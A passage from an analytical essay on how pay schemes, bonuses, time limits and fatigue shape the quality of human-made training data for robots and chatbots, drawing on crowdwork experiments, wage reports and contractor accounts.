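| $2 per item | $24.00 | $40.00 | $2.11 | $2.86 |
| $2 per accepted item | $22.80 | $28.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $2 per accepted item, minus $2 per rejection | $21.60 | $16.00 | $1.89 | $1.14 |

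With pay per item, a hasty operator earns $16 an hour more than a careful one, and the company pays for the hasty operator's six failures an hour. Not paying for failures narrows the gap but does not close it, because the hasty operator still delivers more acceptable work. At 20 attempts an hour, that operator earns 40p dollars, where p is the pass rate. This is less than the careful operator's $22.80 only when p is below 0.57, so a hasty operator who fails 40% of attempts still earns more than a careful one who fails 5%.

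Charging operators for each rejection can make careful work pay better than hasty work. If the charge is c dollars, the careful operator earns 22.80 − 0.6c dollars an hour and the hasty one earns 28 − 6c. They earn the same when the charge is about 96 cents, so a charge of $1 is enough. A bonus for high pass rates would also work if it exceeded $5.20 an hour.

The company's costs give it incentives of its own. Under hourly pay, accepted demonstrations cost less when they come from the hasty operator, so a manager may press for speed even though the operators gain nothing from it. With the $2 charge, haste is cheaper still for the company, and it saves $4 each time it rejects a demonstration instead of accepting it. The company therefore has a reason to reject good work under the same rule that gives operators the best reason to be careful.

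In these figures, every accepted demonstration counts as equally useful. But if the check tests only whether the cup reaches the shelf, it also accepts recordings in which the demonstrator doesn't look around first, the step that taught Maniformer's robot which arm to use. Skipping that step saves time, which is worth money under every rule in the table except hourly pay, and none of the rules reduces pay for skipping it.

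### Effort that nobody measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If putting effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another, tying pay strongly to what the employer measures draws effort away from what it doesn't measure.

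A simplified version shows how this works. Let s be an operator's effort to work fast, which the company measures and rewards at rate w. Let q be the effort to work carefully, which it cannot measure. The operator takes some pride in careful work, worth m per unit of q. Effort is tiring, and because attention is limited, speed and care compete. A number k between 0 and 1 sets how strongly they do. The operator chooses s and q to make this as large as possible:

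ws + mq − s²/2 − q²/2 − ksq

The best choice is where a little more of either effort would bring exactly as much as it costs, which gives w = s + kq and m = q + ks. Solving the two equations gives

s = (w − km)/(1 − k²)  and  q = (m − kw)/(1 − k²)

The minus sign before kw means that a higher reward for speed reduces care, which is the multitask result. If k = 0.5 and m = 1, then at w = 0.5 the operator puts 1 unit of effort into care and makes no special effort to be fast. At w = 1, speed and care each get 0.67 units. At w = 2, the operator puts 2 units into speed and none into care, which is twice the total effort at w = 0.5. The operator takes as much pride in careful work as before, but speed now pays so well that care is no longer worth the effort.

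This may leave the company worse off. If a unit of speed is worth b to the company and a unit of care is worth d, a small increase in w changes the value of the work in proportion to b − kd. With k at 0.5, the value falls whenever care is worth more than twice as much as speed. The company would then get more valuable work from a flat wage, even if it could measure speed perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom's full model also includes workers' dislike of uncertain incomes, which is another reason for weak incentives when measurements are noisy. They also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another.

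The result depends on two conditions. First, a flat wage produces careful work only if operators have another reason to be careful, such as pride or a supervisor. Without one (m = 0), the simplified operator on a flat wage makes no effort. Second, effort on speed must compete with effort on care. If practice makes movements both quicker and smoother, k may be negative, and paying for speed then also improves care.

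Companies could also measure more aspects of the work, but paying for short, smooth movements would penalize useful looking around as well as wasteful detours. Gold questions can test whether raters read closely, but not whether they check a model's facts. The theorem predicts how pay affects conduct, so it is relevant to the first premise, but it is deduced from assumptions. How strongly speed and care compete in a particular job is an empirical question.

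### What robot data pays

In the United States, steering a robot usually pays more than filming chores. OpenTrain AI's *Robot Teleoperator* (2026), a listing for contract work, offers $30 to $55 an hour. Tesla advertised slightly less in 2024, $25.25 to $48 an hour, for people to wear motion-capture suits, according to Rogelberg's *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits* (2024). Pay for filming at home varies more. Claru's *Video Data Collection Specialist* (2026) appears to offer $20 to $30 an hour. Instawork pays about $80 for two hours of footage in Los Angeles, according to Particle.news' *Hundreds in L.A. Paid to Film Chores for Robot Training*. Luel paid $6.60 for an hour of video, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25 for an hour of work.

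In Bengaluru, Instawork pays vendors about a twentieth of its Los Angeles rate. It first offered them 300 rupees an hour for five hours a day, then cut the rate within days to about 200 rupees, or roughly $2. The founder of Objectways described a much smaller gap to Yang, saying that American households earn up to three times as much as workers in Vietnam or India. Some of his customers accept the extra cost because kitchens and even broomsticks differ between countries, and they expect to sell their first robots to Americans.

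None of the vendors whom Kava interviewed had a written contract, and two said the cut came without warning. Instawork says that contributors review the rate before accepting work. The company also advertises a salaried job in Bengaluru at 25,000 rupees a month. Workers in that job perform scripted kitchen tasks under a supervisor, repeating the same task for a whole shift. A vendor paid 200 rupees an hour would earn the same by recording five hours a day for 25 days, while still running a shop. The two groups probably produce very different data, partly because they are paid differently and partly because the salaried workers follow a script.

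Some Indian workers appear to earn even less. BriefTea's *Indian workers film daily tasks to train AI robots*, a short summary of a BBC report from October 2026, puts pay at $5 to $10 for eight to ten hours of recorded work, or 50 cents to $1.25 an hour.

In China, 20 yuan an hour, or about $3, seems to be a common rate. Gao Bo, a mother in Shandong province, earns that much for filming chores six hours a day, according to Rest of World. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports the same rate, or 200 yuan a day, for workers who record everyday tasks with sensors but no robot. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) reports that Longyu Big Data advertises 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month for collectors who work from home.

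Hu also interviewed Wang Yanan, a full-time collector at Shanxi Boyue Technology who can record more than 200 clips a day. Wang usually earns 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, but only about 5,000 when tasks are fewer or harder. This suggests that part of Wang's pay depends on output and that the company does not fully compensate for difficulty. If so, collectors have a reason to avoid hard tasks, which may be the most useful ones for training robots.

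In some Chinese factories, the payment for data goes to the owner. Unless the owner shares it, workers still earn only their ordinary factory wage. The recordings would then reflect the incentives of the assembly line, including any pressure to work fast, more than those of the data business. Carson Lin, a data supplier in Dongguan, told Rest of World that some owners hesitate to allow recording because they worry that cameras and wrist sensors would slow their workers down.

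Other companies recruit across many countries. Micro1 pays around $15 an hour, according to Humanoid Guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots*, and an analyst told Yang that rates range from $5 to $20 depending on the region. OpenTrain AI's *Egocentric Video Data Collection Specialist* page lists one job in Latin America at $6 per hour of accepted video and another, filming commercial or industrial work, at $8 to $12 an hour.

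Workers paid only for accepted hours earn less per hour worked than the rate suggests. The Los Angeles Times article *Why people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* describes a couple who earned nothing for a recording because reviewers objected to steam from the dish they were cooking. At a robot training center in Hubei, a trainer named Chen gets about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day, according to *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs*. A center that paid only for usable hours would have to pay about 2.3 times an ordinary hourly wage to give Chen the same daily income. Chen spends the rest of the day correcting movements and repeating trials, and a worker who wasn't paid for that time might settle for the first recording that passed.

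### What language data pays, and who sets the pace

Pay for language data depends heavily on expertise. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, who earned $15 an hour writing requests and judging the answers for a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. That was a few cents more than the British minimum wage at the time. Mercor said in October 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. Pay may vary widely between fields, however, and the company has an interest in making the work look attractive.

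Workers paid by the hour may still be under pressure to hurry, because the developer may pay their vendor by the task. Suppose a developer pays a vendor $50 for each written answer, and the vendor pays its writers $30 an hour. An answer that takes an hour leaves the vendor $20 for other costs and profit. One that takes 40 minutes leaves $30, and one that takes 100 minutes leaves nothing. The writers earn the same hourly rate in each case, so a vendor that wants faster work has to use other means, such as targets, time limits or the threat of giving the next project to someone else.

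In its guide to purchasing data, Micro1 warns buyers that vendors under this arrangement have a strong incentive to tell workers to finish as fast as possible and to stretch the limits of the agreed quality. Researchers who recorded only how the writers were paid would classify them as hourly workers and might wrongly expect them to take their time.

Micro1 and Mercor both recommend that developers pay by the hour, with the vendor adding a percentage to the worker's wage. Both companies sell labor on these terms, so they have a financial interest in the recommendation. With a 30 percent fee, the vendor earns $9 if a $30-an-hour writer spends one hour on an answer and $18 if the writer spends two. The vendor therefore earns more when workers are slower or better paid. Mercor acknowledges that hourly workers have little incentive to be efficient and that vendors may recommend overqualified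 people.

Their case against pay per task is still plausible. Micro1 argues that it discourages workers from rereading instructions or asking questions, and Mercor adds that workers skip difficult tasks, which leaves the dataset with too many easy ones. Both effects follow from paying by the number of tasks completed, but the companies support their claims with reasoning rather than measurements. Mercor suggests, among other remedies for slow hourly work, limiting the paid time per task. It concedes that this would discourage workers from taking on complex tasks, which is much the same problem it sees with pay per task.

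### Rewards behind some well-known datasets

OpenAI hired Minecraft players through the freelancing site Upwork for $20 per hour of play, minus fees and taxes. The results in its paper are based on about 4,500 hours of recordings, which cost around $90,000. At first, players only had to play as they normally would. OpenAI used the recordings to train a model to infer from video which keys and mouse movements a player had used. Almost any play was useful for that, and an hour of wandering around did no harm, so hourly pay suited the purpose well.

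Later, OpenAI asked for specific achievements, such as collecting as much wood as possible or building a basic house in 10 minutes, and a timer ended each attempt after 20 minutes. It recorded about 420 hours of house building for about $8,000, so the hourly rate seems to have stayed about the same. Players who built quickly or well earned no more than the others, and OpenAI relied on instructions and the timer to make them play with a purpose.

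The software company Databricks asked its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries and creative prose for its language model Dolly 2.0, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). When it released the data, Databricks said it had held a contest with a large award for the top 20 contributors. Only one employee in 250 could win, so the award was a strong incentive mainly for those close to the top 20. If the ranking depended on the number of entries, it also favored short ones. Most employees who took part must have had other reasons to write, such as interest in the project or a wish to please their managers.

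Volunteers wrote the answers for two other datasets in return for recognition. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, a multilingual collection whose organizers used points to encourage contributions. Unless the score also depends on quality, points for each entry have the same weakness as pay per item, because a volunteer can climb the ranking by writing many short answers.

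*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme meant to address that weakness. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations with an imaginary assistant. Writing a reply as the assistant earned more points than writing an opening request, because it took more effort. The project withheld many of the points until other volunteers had judged the reply. A high ranking added points, while down-votes or a spam label took them away. Point totals set each volunteer's level and rank on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" of the users with the most complaints against them.

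This scheme combines pay per accepted item with a bonus and a penalty, but in points instead of money. It rewards answers that other volunteers like. A volunteer who spends half an hour checking a fact earns more points for it only if the people ranking the answer notice, and a confident, well-written answer that is wrong may score just as well.

Although replies earned more points, volunteers still wrote more opening requests than the project could use. The project chose among them by lottery, and 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations were single requests still waiting to be drawn. This is weak evidence for the first premise, because Kilcher and colleagues did not vary the points and many volunteers said they enjoyed writing replies most. Without the extra points, the imbalance might have been greater or about the same. A small number of very active volunteers also wrote a large share of the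 dataset, so a model trained on it learns disproportionately from their habits. Leaderboards may have encouraged these volunteers, although some people would probably have contributed far more than others anyway.

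## Experiments on pay and other rewards

Researchers can isolate the effect of a reward, such as OpenAssistant's points, by giving similar people the same task and assigning their rewards at random. Most such experiments involve online workers who label images or check data, and far fewer involve people who steer robots.

### Three pay rules for the same task

One of the clearest comparisons of pay schemes is *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013), which used a task from the website Planet Hunters. Volunteers on the site search for planets in graphs of stars' brightness recorded by the Kepler space telescope. They look for the slight dip, lasting a few hours, that occurs when a planet passes in front of its star. The study gave the same kind of graph to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

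The workers drew a box around each dip they saw. The team randomly assigned them to earn a fixed sum per graph, per box or per minute. None of these payments depended on accuracy, which the team could measure because some graphs contained artificial dips.

In a pilot, the team set the three rates so that anyone who worked like the volunteers would earn $4.80 an hour. The per-box group earned almost $11 an hour, because its members worked faster than the volunteers and drew far more boxes. The team then cut the rates per box and per graph and repeated the experiment with 356 new workers.

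| | Pay per box ($0.0197) | Pay per graph ($0.0331) | Pay per minute ($0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per hour | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 28.0 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Boxes per graph | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Share of boxes that were correct | 63.5% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Share of dips found | 48.5% | 45.4% | 49.7% |

Each group did more of what it was paid for. The per-graph group was the fastest and missed the most dips. The per-box group drew about 40 percent more boxes than the per-minute group, and more of them were wrong. The per-minute group spent 62 percent longer on each graph than the per-graph group. Most of that extra time was not idle, although the per-minute group was idle for about 15 percent of a session, compared with 10 percent for the per-graph group. At these speeds, each graph cost the employer 4.6 cents when pay was per minute and 3.3 cents when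 it was per graph, so the employer paid 40 percent more to find about a tenth more of the dips.

This is experimental evidence for the first premise, and the extra boxes reflect a systematic habit rather than random error. The workers who drew them may not have been dishonest. Many of the graphs were ambiguous, and Mao and colleagues suggest that a worker may subconsciously "see" more dips when each one pays. The differences in the table arose even though the team had blocked the crudest ways of exploiting the rules. Workers could not spend less than five seconds on a graph, draw more than eight boxes on it or stay idle for more than three minutes.

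Many workers said they had stopped because they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some feared rejection, which would cost them their earnings and lower the approval rating that many other employers look at. So even a flat payment on this marketplace works a little like pay per accepted item. The three groups might have differed more without the threat of rejection.

Raising pay can have different effects from changing the rule for earning it. In an experiment that Mao and colleagues summarize, Mason and Watts (2009) offered workers different fixed sums per task. Better-paid workers completed more tasks, but the quality of their work did not improve. Mason and Watts also found that workers put in more effort when they were paid only for finishing a whole batch than when they were paid for each task.

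Changing pay may affect the quality of work more than the level of pay does. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), whose study Mao and colleagues also summarize, found that the size of a performance-based payment did not by itself affect quality, but that quality rose when the payment was raised partway through a session and fell when it was lowered. If the same is true of people who film their work, Instawork's cut from 300 to 200 rupees an hour in Bengaluru may have affected the recordings more than paying 200 rupees from the start would have.

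Outside online work, the best-known example is Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields. Lazear (2000) found that productivity rose 44 percent after the company switched from hourly wages to pay per item, and its workers earned more too. A company policy discouraged careless work under the new scheme. Robot data companies may find such a policy harder to design, because a badly fitted windshield is easier to notice than a grasp made without looking first.

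### Bonuses for accuracy

If pay per item encourages haste, an employer could try paying for accuracy directly. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested an accuracy bonus alongside a change in instructions. They asked 307 people to judge from 100 photographs of building entrances whether each entrance was accessible by wheelchair.

One randomly chosen group received clear rules. An accessible entrance could not have steps, a curb could be at most two centimeters high, and a ramp needed a handrail. A second group received a less complete version of these rules. A third received only the vague standard that wheelchair users should be able to enter without another person's help. Half the participants in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 base pay if at least eight out of ten of their answers, chosen at random, were correct.

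Clear rules improved accuracy much more than the bonus did. Participants with clear rules labeled 85.6 percent of the images correctly, compared with 76.8 percent for those with incomplete rules and 74.9 percent for those with the vague standard. Moving from the vague standard to clear rules was a relative improvement of 14 percent. Average accuracy was 80.1 percent with the bonus and 78.2 percent without it, an improvement that Laux and colleagues put at 3 percent. Of the three instruction groups, only the one with clear rules showed a statistically significant effect from the bonus. Participants with both clear rules and a bonus were the most accurate, at 87.5 percent according to the abstract and 86.7 percent according to the results section.

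They were also the slowest, taking 3.4 seconds per image, about a third longer than the fastest group. Across all instructions, people with the bonus took 27 percent longer than those without it. The bonus changed how they worked, though much of the extra time did not lead to correct answers.

The bonus rule may explain part of this. Someone who labeled 85 of the 100 images correctly had about an 83 percent chance of passing the check on ten answers. With 87 correct, the chance was about 88 percent. Labeling two more images correctly therefore raised the expected bonus by only about 15 pence. People given the vague standard had more room to improve, but however carefully they looked at the images, they could not learn from that standard that a ramp needed a handrail.

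The size of the bonus relative to base pay is also uncertain. The bonus groups' instructions gave the base pay as £4.50 per hour, but the researchers report paying £4.50 for the whole task, which took less than five minutes on average. A participant who believed the instructions would have expected about 35 pence in base pay and seen the £3 bonus as more than eight times that amount.

The researchers used the clear rules to decide which answers were correct, so a person given the vague standard could reasonably call a ramp without a handrail accessible and still lose a point. This probably exaggerates the measured benefit of clear rules, but it does not affect the comparison between people who had the same instructions with and without a bonus.

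Even so, both groups were much less accurate on inaccessible entrances than on accessible ones. People with the vague standard correctly labeled only 60 percent of the inaccessible entrances, compared with 76 percent for people with clear rules. A model trained on labels from the vague-standard group could learn to overlook barriers.

In a later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance*, Laux et al. (2025) argue that developers have an economic incentive to invest in both. The experiment supports investing in guidance more strongly. An employer can write the rules once and use them for any number of images, but has to keep paying the bonus.

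Bonuses had even less effect in a larger experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. They randomly varied whether participants could earn a performance bonus, whether the first three of ten figures were right or wrong, and whether participants had to correct the figures they rejected. The bonus had no consistent effect, but requiring corrections made participants more likely to accept wrong figures.

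That second result may be more useful to an employer. Under the stricter rule, participants could save work by agreeing with the machine, and some apparently did. The effort an honest answer takes can therefore act as an incentive, and here it had a clearer effect than money. Participants who were skeptical of AI also caught more errors than those who favored automation, but the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so other differences between the groups could be responsible.

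Earlier research on bonuses is similarly mixed. Beck and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2015) as evidence that performance-based pay can help, but they also cite two studies that found no effect. Ho and colleagues proposed that a bonus improves quality only on tasks where trying harder produces better work, which could explain some of the disagreement. The entrance experiment fits this idea, since the bonus helped most clearly when people knew what to look for. A robot operator with a laggy video link, like someone given a vague standard, might be willing to do better but unable to.

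These experiments are also hard to compare because researchers seldom explain their choice of reward. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI, and found that researchers usually gave no reason for the amounts. A bonus that fails in one study may have been too small for participants to care about.

### A bonus tied to a score

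Bonuses seemed to work better at Meta. In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022) paid people to give commands to a simulated agent in a world of colored blocks. A worker might type "build a box" or tell the agent to move to the left of a cube, then report whether it had understood. The team wanted many varied commands because these were more likely to expose misunderstandings that training could correct.

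The team first added a picture of a traffic light that showed workers how well they were doing. Its color depended on a score out of ten, which combined the number of commands a worker typed, how varied they were and how much they differed from everything earlier workers had typed. In the next round, the team lowered the base pay and added a bonus tied to this score. Workers could watch their expected bonus change after every command. Nearly all workers reached the green band, compared with about two-thirds in the previous round.

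The two rounds took place at different times, and the team did not assign workers to them at random. A recording bug also destroyed half the scores from the earlier round. The result suggests that the bonus changed what workers did, but because of these problems it is weaker evidence than the experiments with entrances and graphs provide.

A higher score also does not necessarily mean better commands, because the formula measures variety by counting changed words, and a strange command could score as well as a useful one. The number of language errors collected per dollar is a more independent measure. It rose by about 13 percent when the bonus began, although workers also earned more for their time. Earlier changes to the instructions and the screen had already tripled it. The score did not reward accurate error reporting, and over the whole project workers flagged only an estimated 43 percent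 of the agent's language errors.

### Candy, challenge and a leaderboard

In the RoboCrowd experiment, Mirchandani and colleagues put a robot near a university café for two weeks and let anyone with a university card try it. Visitors moved a pair of mechanical arms by hand, and a second pair behind plexiglass copied the movements. They were not paid, but they could keep any candy the robot delivered to them. The experiment recorded 817 sessions with 231 people.

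On the first day, visitors could pick up either a Hi-Chew or a Tootsie Roll. The two tasks were almost equally difficult, but in a separate survey of 16 people, 81 percent had preferred the Hi-Chew. Visitors spent twice as much time on the Hi-Chew task. Since little else differed between the tasks, the candy probably explains most of the gap. The candy influenced which demonstrations the researchers got, a form of the first premise, but the comparison does not show that a better reward made anyone steer more carefully.

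Later in the experiment, both tasks offered a Hi-Chew, one from an open bin and the other from a closed Ziploc bag. Visitors spent 4.18 times as long on the bag task. Mirchandani and colleagues attribute this to the appeal of a challenge. They may well be right, but opening a bag, taking out a candy and closing the bag again takes longer than reaching into a bin, so the number of attempts must have differed by less than the time did. The bag task also earned 20 points on the leaderboard, compared with 10 for the bin task. Awarding equal points and counting attempts instead of time would have measured interest more cleanly.

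Still, the visitors were drawn to hard tasks, whereas Mercor expects people paid per task to skip them. Someone who has come to play with a robot loses no pay by spending several minutes on a plastic bag. The visitors' freedom also produced a lot of material outside the assigned tasks, because they spent 36 percent of their time on free play, such as trying to make the robot unwrap a candy.

People who looked at the leaderboard recorded more demonstrations than people who didn't, and their average quality was higher. This is only a correlation, because visitors chose whether to look. Competitive or skilled people may have been more curious about their rank, and anyone who stayed longer had more chances to check it. The researchers would have had to show the leaderboard to a random half of the visitors to measure its effect. The points also depended partly on trust, since visitors reported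 whether their own attempts had succeeded.

### Whether pay drives out interest

Visitors to the café worked without wages, and most said they found it fun. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) want developers to rely more on this kind of motivation, which psychologists call intrinsic. They think money can weaken it, an effect known as crowding out.

The argument draws on two psychological theories. According to one, people work out their own motives partly by watching what they do, so someone paid for a hobby may start to think they do it for money. According to the other, people need to feel they are acting freely, and a reward can make an activity feel like an obligation. Santy and colleagues expect these effects to create a vicious circle on data platforms, in which companies respond to workers' loss of interest by offering more money and tightening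 control, and workers respond by looking for shortcuts, such as having a chatbot do the task.

Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study of preschool children who already liked to draw. Some children were promised a reward for drawing, some received one as a surprise, and some received nothing. Later, when no reward was offered, the children promised one spent less time drawing than the others. The pictures they had made for the reward were also slightly worse.

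The loss of interest after the reward stops may matter little to a data company, since few people would keep folding towels for one without pay. The difference in quality is more relevant, but it was small, and the children already enjoyed drawing. Whether crowding out is a serious risk therefore depends on how interesting the work is. Laux and colleagues report that reviews combining many experiments agree that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting tasks but disagree about their effect on interesting ones.

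Rani N., who folds towels on camera all day, probably enjoys the task too little for pay to reduce that enjoyment much. The risk of pay reducing enjoyment seems greater for professionals who write example answers in their own field, or for volunteers such as those in OpenAssistant, many of whom liked writing replies. Even for them, a reward need not make the work less enjoyable. The people who gave commands to Meta's block-building agent told Sun and colleagues that the bonus made the task clearer and more enjoyable.

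Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people contribute a lot of good material. But these contributors choose their own subjects, and nobody can assign them repetitive tasks such as grasping a water bottle a thousand times. The planet search offers a closer comparison, because volunteers and paid workers looked at the same graphs. Volunteers found 51.8 percent of the dips, and 65.6 percent of their boxes were correct. Workers paid by the minute found slightly fewer dips, 49.7 percent, but 71.3 percent of their boxes were correct. The volunteers' accuracy fell less on difficult graphs.

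Neither the volunteers nor the paid workers were clearly better overall, which counts against a simple rule that unpaid work is better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because the volunteers included dedicated amateur astronomers, the paid workers had only a short tutorial, and the two groups used different versions of the drawing tool.

Santy and colleagues suggest collecting data through games that people already want to play, and recognizing contributors afterwards so that the reward does not become the reason for taking part. They do not propose abolishing payment. Recognizing people afterwards would fit the drawing experiment, in which surprise rewards did no apparent harm, but it seems less suited to people who need to know in advance what they will earn.

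### Money and effort in different countries

Many of the people who record demonstrations live in India or China, but experiments on incentives often recruit Americans. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* (Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues, 2024) tested whether money has the same effect everywhere. In the main task, which resembled real data work, participants decided whether images showed a building and were told that their answers would help train an image classifier. They could stop after ten images and still receive their full base pay.

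In one experiment, some participants could earn an extra 5 cents for every ten images. Others received no extra money, and some of these read a message about how much other people usually did. Compared with the groups that did not get it, the extra pay raised the number of images by 109.5 percent in the United Kingdom and 19.9 percent in China.

These two samples were not closely matched. The British participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and the Chinese participants came from student networks on social media. Five cents also buys more in China than in Britain. When the researchers later compared the United States with Mexico and South Africa, they therefore used online work platforms in each country and adjusted pay for local prices. Money's advantage was again larger among the Americans.

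Medvedev and colleagues explain the pattern by how people understand a job. They think people in rich Western countries tend to treat work as an exchange in which they owe what the contract specifies, while workers elsewhere more often see a relationship with the employer and do more than the minimum even when nobody pays them for it. A final experiment supports this explanation because the researchers randomly assigned 2,065 bilingual Facebook users in India to do the task in English or Hindi. Effort was 52 percent higher with money than with a psychological incentive in English, and 27 percent higher in Hindi.

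*Monetary and Psychological Incentives Across Cultures* (Medvedev, 2024) describes a follow-up in 40 countries that measured how often online workers continued past the minimum their pay required. The results again suggested that people in the wealthy West are the most likely to trade effort strictly for money, at least on low-paid tasks.

A company that tests a bonus on Americans could therefore overestimate its effect in Chennai or Qingdao. The experiments compared extra incentives on top of a fixed fee and did not test whether that fee was adequate, so they are not evidence that people in poorer countries don't mind low pay. They also measured effort mainly by the amount of work done. More images per worker would help a developer only if the answers remained correct, and the planet search shows that speed and accuracy don't always improve together.

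### Which experiments trained a model

The experiments on planets, building entrances, greenhouse gas figures and effort across countries measured what people did, but none of the teams trained a model on the results. Their evidence bears on the first premise and doesn't show whether a model would learn the extra boxes or the missed barriers.

Over 22 rounds, Sun and colleagues collected commands, had other workers correct the agent's misunderstandings, and retrained the part of the agent that interprets language. From the eleventh round, they did the same for the part that recognizes objects. Both parts improved on new test data. But the team did not train separate models on commands from before and after the bonus, so it is unknown how much of the improvement was due to pay.

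Mirchandani and colleagues came closest to connecting a reward with a robot's behavior. They compared three ways of training a policy for each of six tasks. The first used only expert demonstrations. The second added the visitors' demonstrations of the task, regardless of quality. The third started with this mixture and finished with only expert demonstrations.

| Task | Experts only | Experts and visitors mixed | Mixed, then experts only |
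|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Hi-Chew | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Pick up a Tootsie Roll | 42.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Pick up a Hershey's Kiss | 20.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Pick up a Hi-Chew, in the scene with the bag | 20.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Fill a cup with jelly beans | 48.9% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| Take a Hi-Chew from a closed bag | 5.4% | 17.1% | 22.1% |

The first four rows give success rates over 40 trials. The last two give the average share of steps completed, because no policy finished either task. Mixing in the visitors' recordings made the robot worse at four of the six tasks. Ending the training with expert data turned two of these losses into gains, but the jelly bean policy still did far worse than the one trained only on expert data. The visitors' recordings of that task were especially varied.

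Policies trained on the visitors' recordings learned to try again after a failed grasp, a useful habit that the experts had not demonstrated. But visitors also sometimes grabbed several candies at once, and some of the policies did the same when they should have picked up one. The researchers saw unhelpful behavior of this kind even in policies that had finished their training on expert data, so the last stage did not always remove it.

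All four premises may hold in this case. Visitors could keep the candy, which gave them a reason to take more than one. Recordings of this scored lower on the researchers' quality scale but were still included in the mixed training data. The robot then also took more than one candy, in some cases even after further training on better examples. The first premise is the least certain, because a beginner with a clumsy gripper might also pick up several candies by accident. To distinguish accidents from the effect of the reward, the researchers could have let a random half of the visitors keep only one candy, however many they grabbed, and trained a separate policy on each half's recordings.

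## Time pressure and fatigue

Employers can make people hurry through time limits and quotas as well as pay. Workers in the experiments with planets and building entrances largely decided how long to spend on each item, but many employers limit the minutes per task or demand a certain output per shift. Long hours can wear people out even when nobody is rushing them.

### Deadlines, quotas and tiredness

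A time limit on each task affects the first task of the day as much as the last. A teleoperator with 30 seconds to put a cup on a shelf will probably skip inessential steps, such as leaning over to look before choosing a hand. If the software discards attempts that run over, the dataset also loses the most awkward arrangements of cup and shelf, because those take longest. A rater who runs out of time has to stop checking and judge by whatever stood out.

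An output quota lets workers choose how long to spend on each task. Like pay, it encourages short recordings if it is set in demonstrations and long ones if it is set in hours. A rater who has to judge 100 answers in a shift saves the most time by rushing the hardest ones, which need the most attention.

Fatigue builds up over hours, even when workers have no target to meet. It causes random errors, such as a missed grasp or a misread sentence, and may also cause systematic habits. Operators with aching shoulders may all settle on the movement that takes the least effort, and tired raters may all drift toward middling scores. An employer could distinguish the effects of fatigue from those of a deadline by putting the tasks in random order and comparing the same people's work in their first and last hours, since a deadline would affect both.

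### A few minutes per answer

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes internal documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for checking one of the chatbot's answers. Some answers concerned medication doses or state laws, subjects in which the raters had no particular expertise. Under the guidelines, raters were supposed to look for misleading content using their current knowledge or a quick web search, but they did not have to check facts rigorously when judging helpfulness. One example answer gave the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film, which the guidelines treated as a minor error.

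Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the contractor Appen, warned Congress that the pace could make the chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". He also said that software flagged people for taking too long, which Google disputed. Google replied that some raters judge tone or presentation instead of accuracy, that it has other ways to improve accuracy, and that ratings don't directly affect its models' output. The last point would be true even if the ratings trained a reward model, because they would then affect the output indirectly.

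Alba reports that writers at the contractor Accenture, who produced example answers for the same chatbot, had the job of filing as many responses as possible each day. They might write a poem about dragons in Shakespearean style one day and debug code the next.

Deadlines still seemed to be common two years later. In a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers, published in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 69 percent had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60 percent at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time allowed, and 33 percent did so frequently. Skipping may protect one rater's accuracy, but it can leave the hard tasks to people more willing to guess.

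A union and an advocacy group organized the survey and recruited through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. They asked about accuracy but didn't measure it. The survey offers some support for the first premise, but its evidence about how time affected the work comes from the workers' own accounts.

Some of these deadlines are enforced through pay. A rater at Telus, another of Google's contractors, described having five minutes to review a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At $14 an hour, the top of the range a colleague reported, the task pays $1.17, so a rater who spends ten minutes on it earns $7 an hour. The job is nominally hourly, but the cap on paid time makes it reward speed as per-item pay does.

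Other tasks expire after a set time. A former worker on the platform Outlier described a one-hour limit, after which the task vanished and the worker earned nothing. A worker with two minutes left would get full pay for a mediocre answer but nothing for a better one that took three more minutes. A developer could check for this effect by looking at whether submissions cluster just before the limit and whether they are worse than others.

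### What a hurried rater goes by

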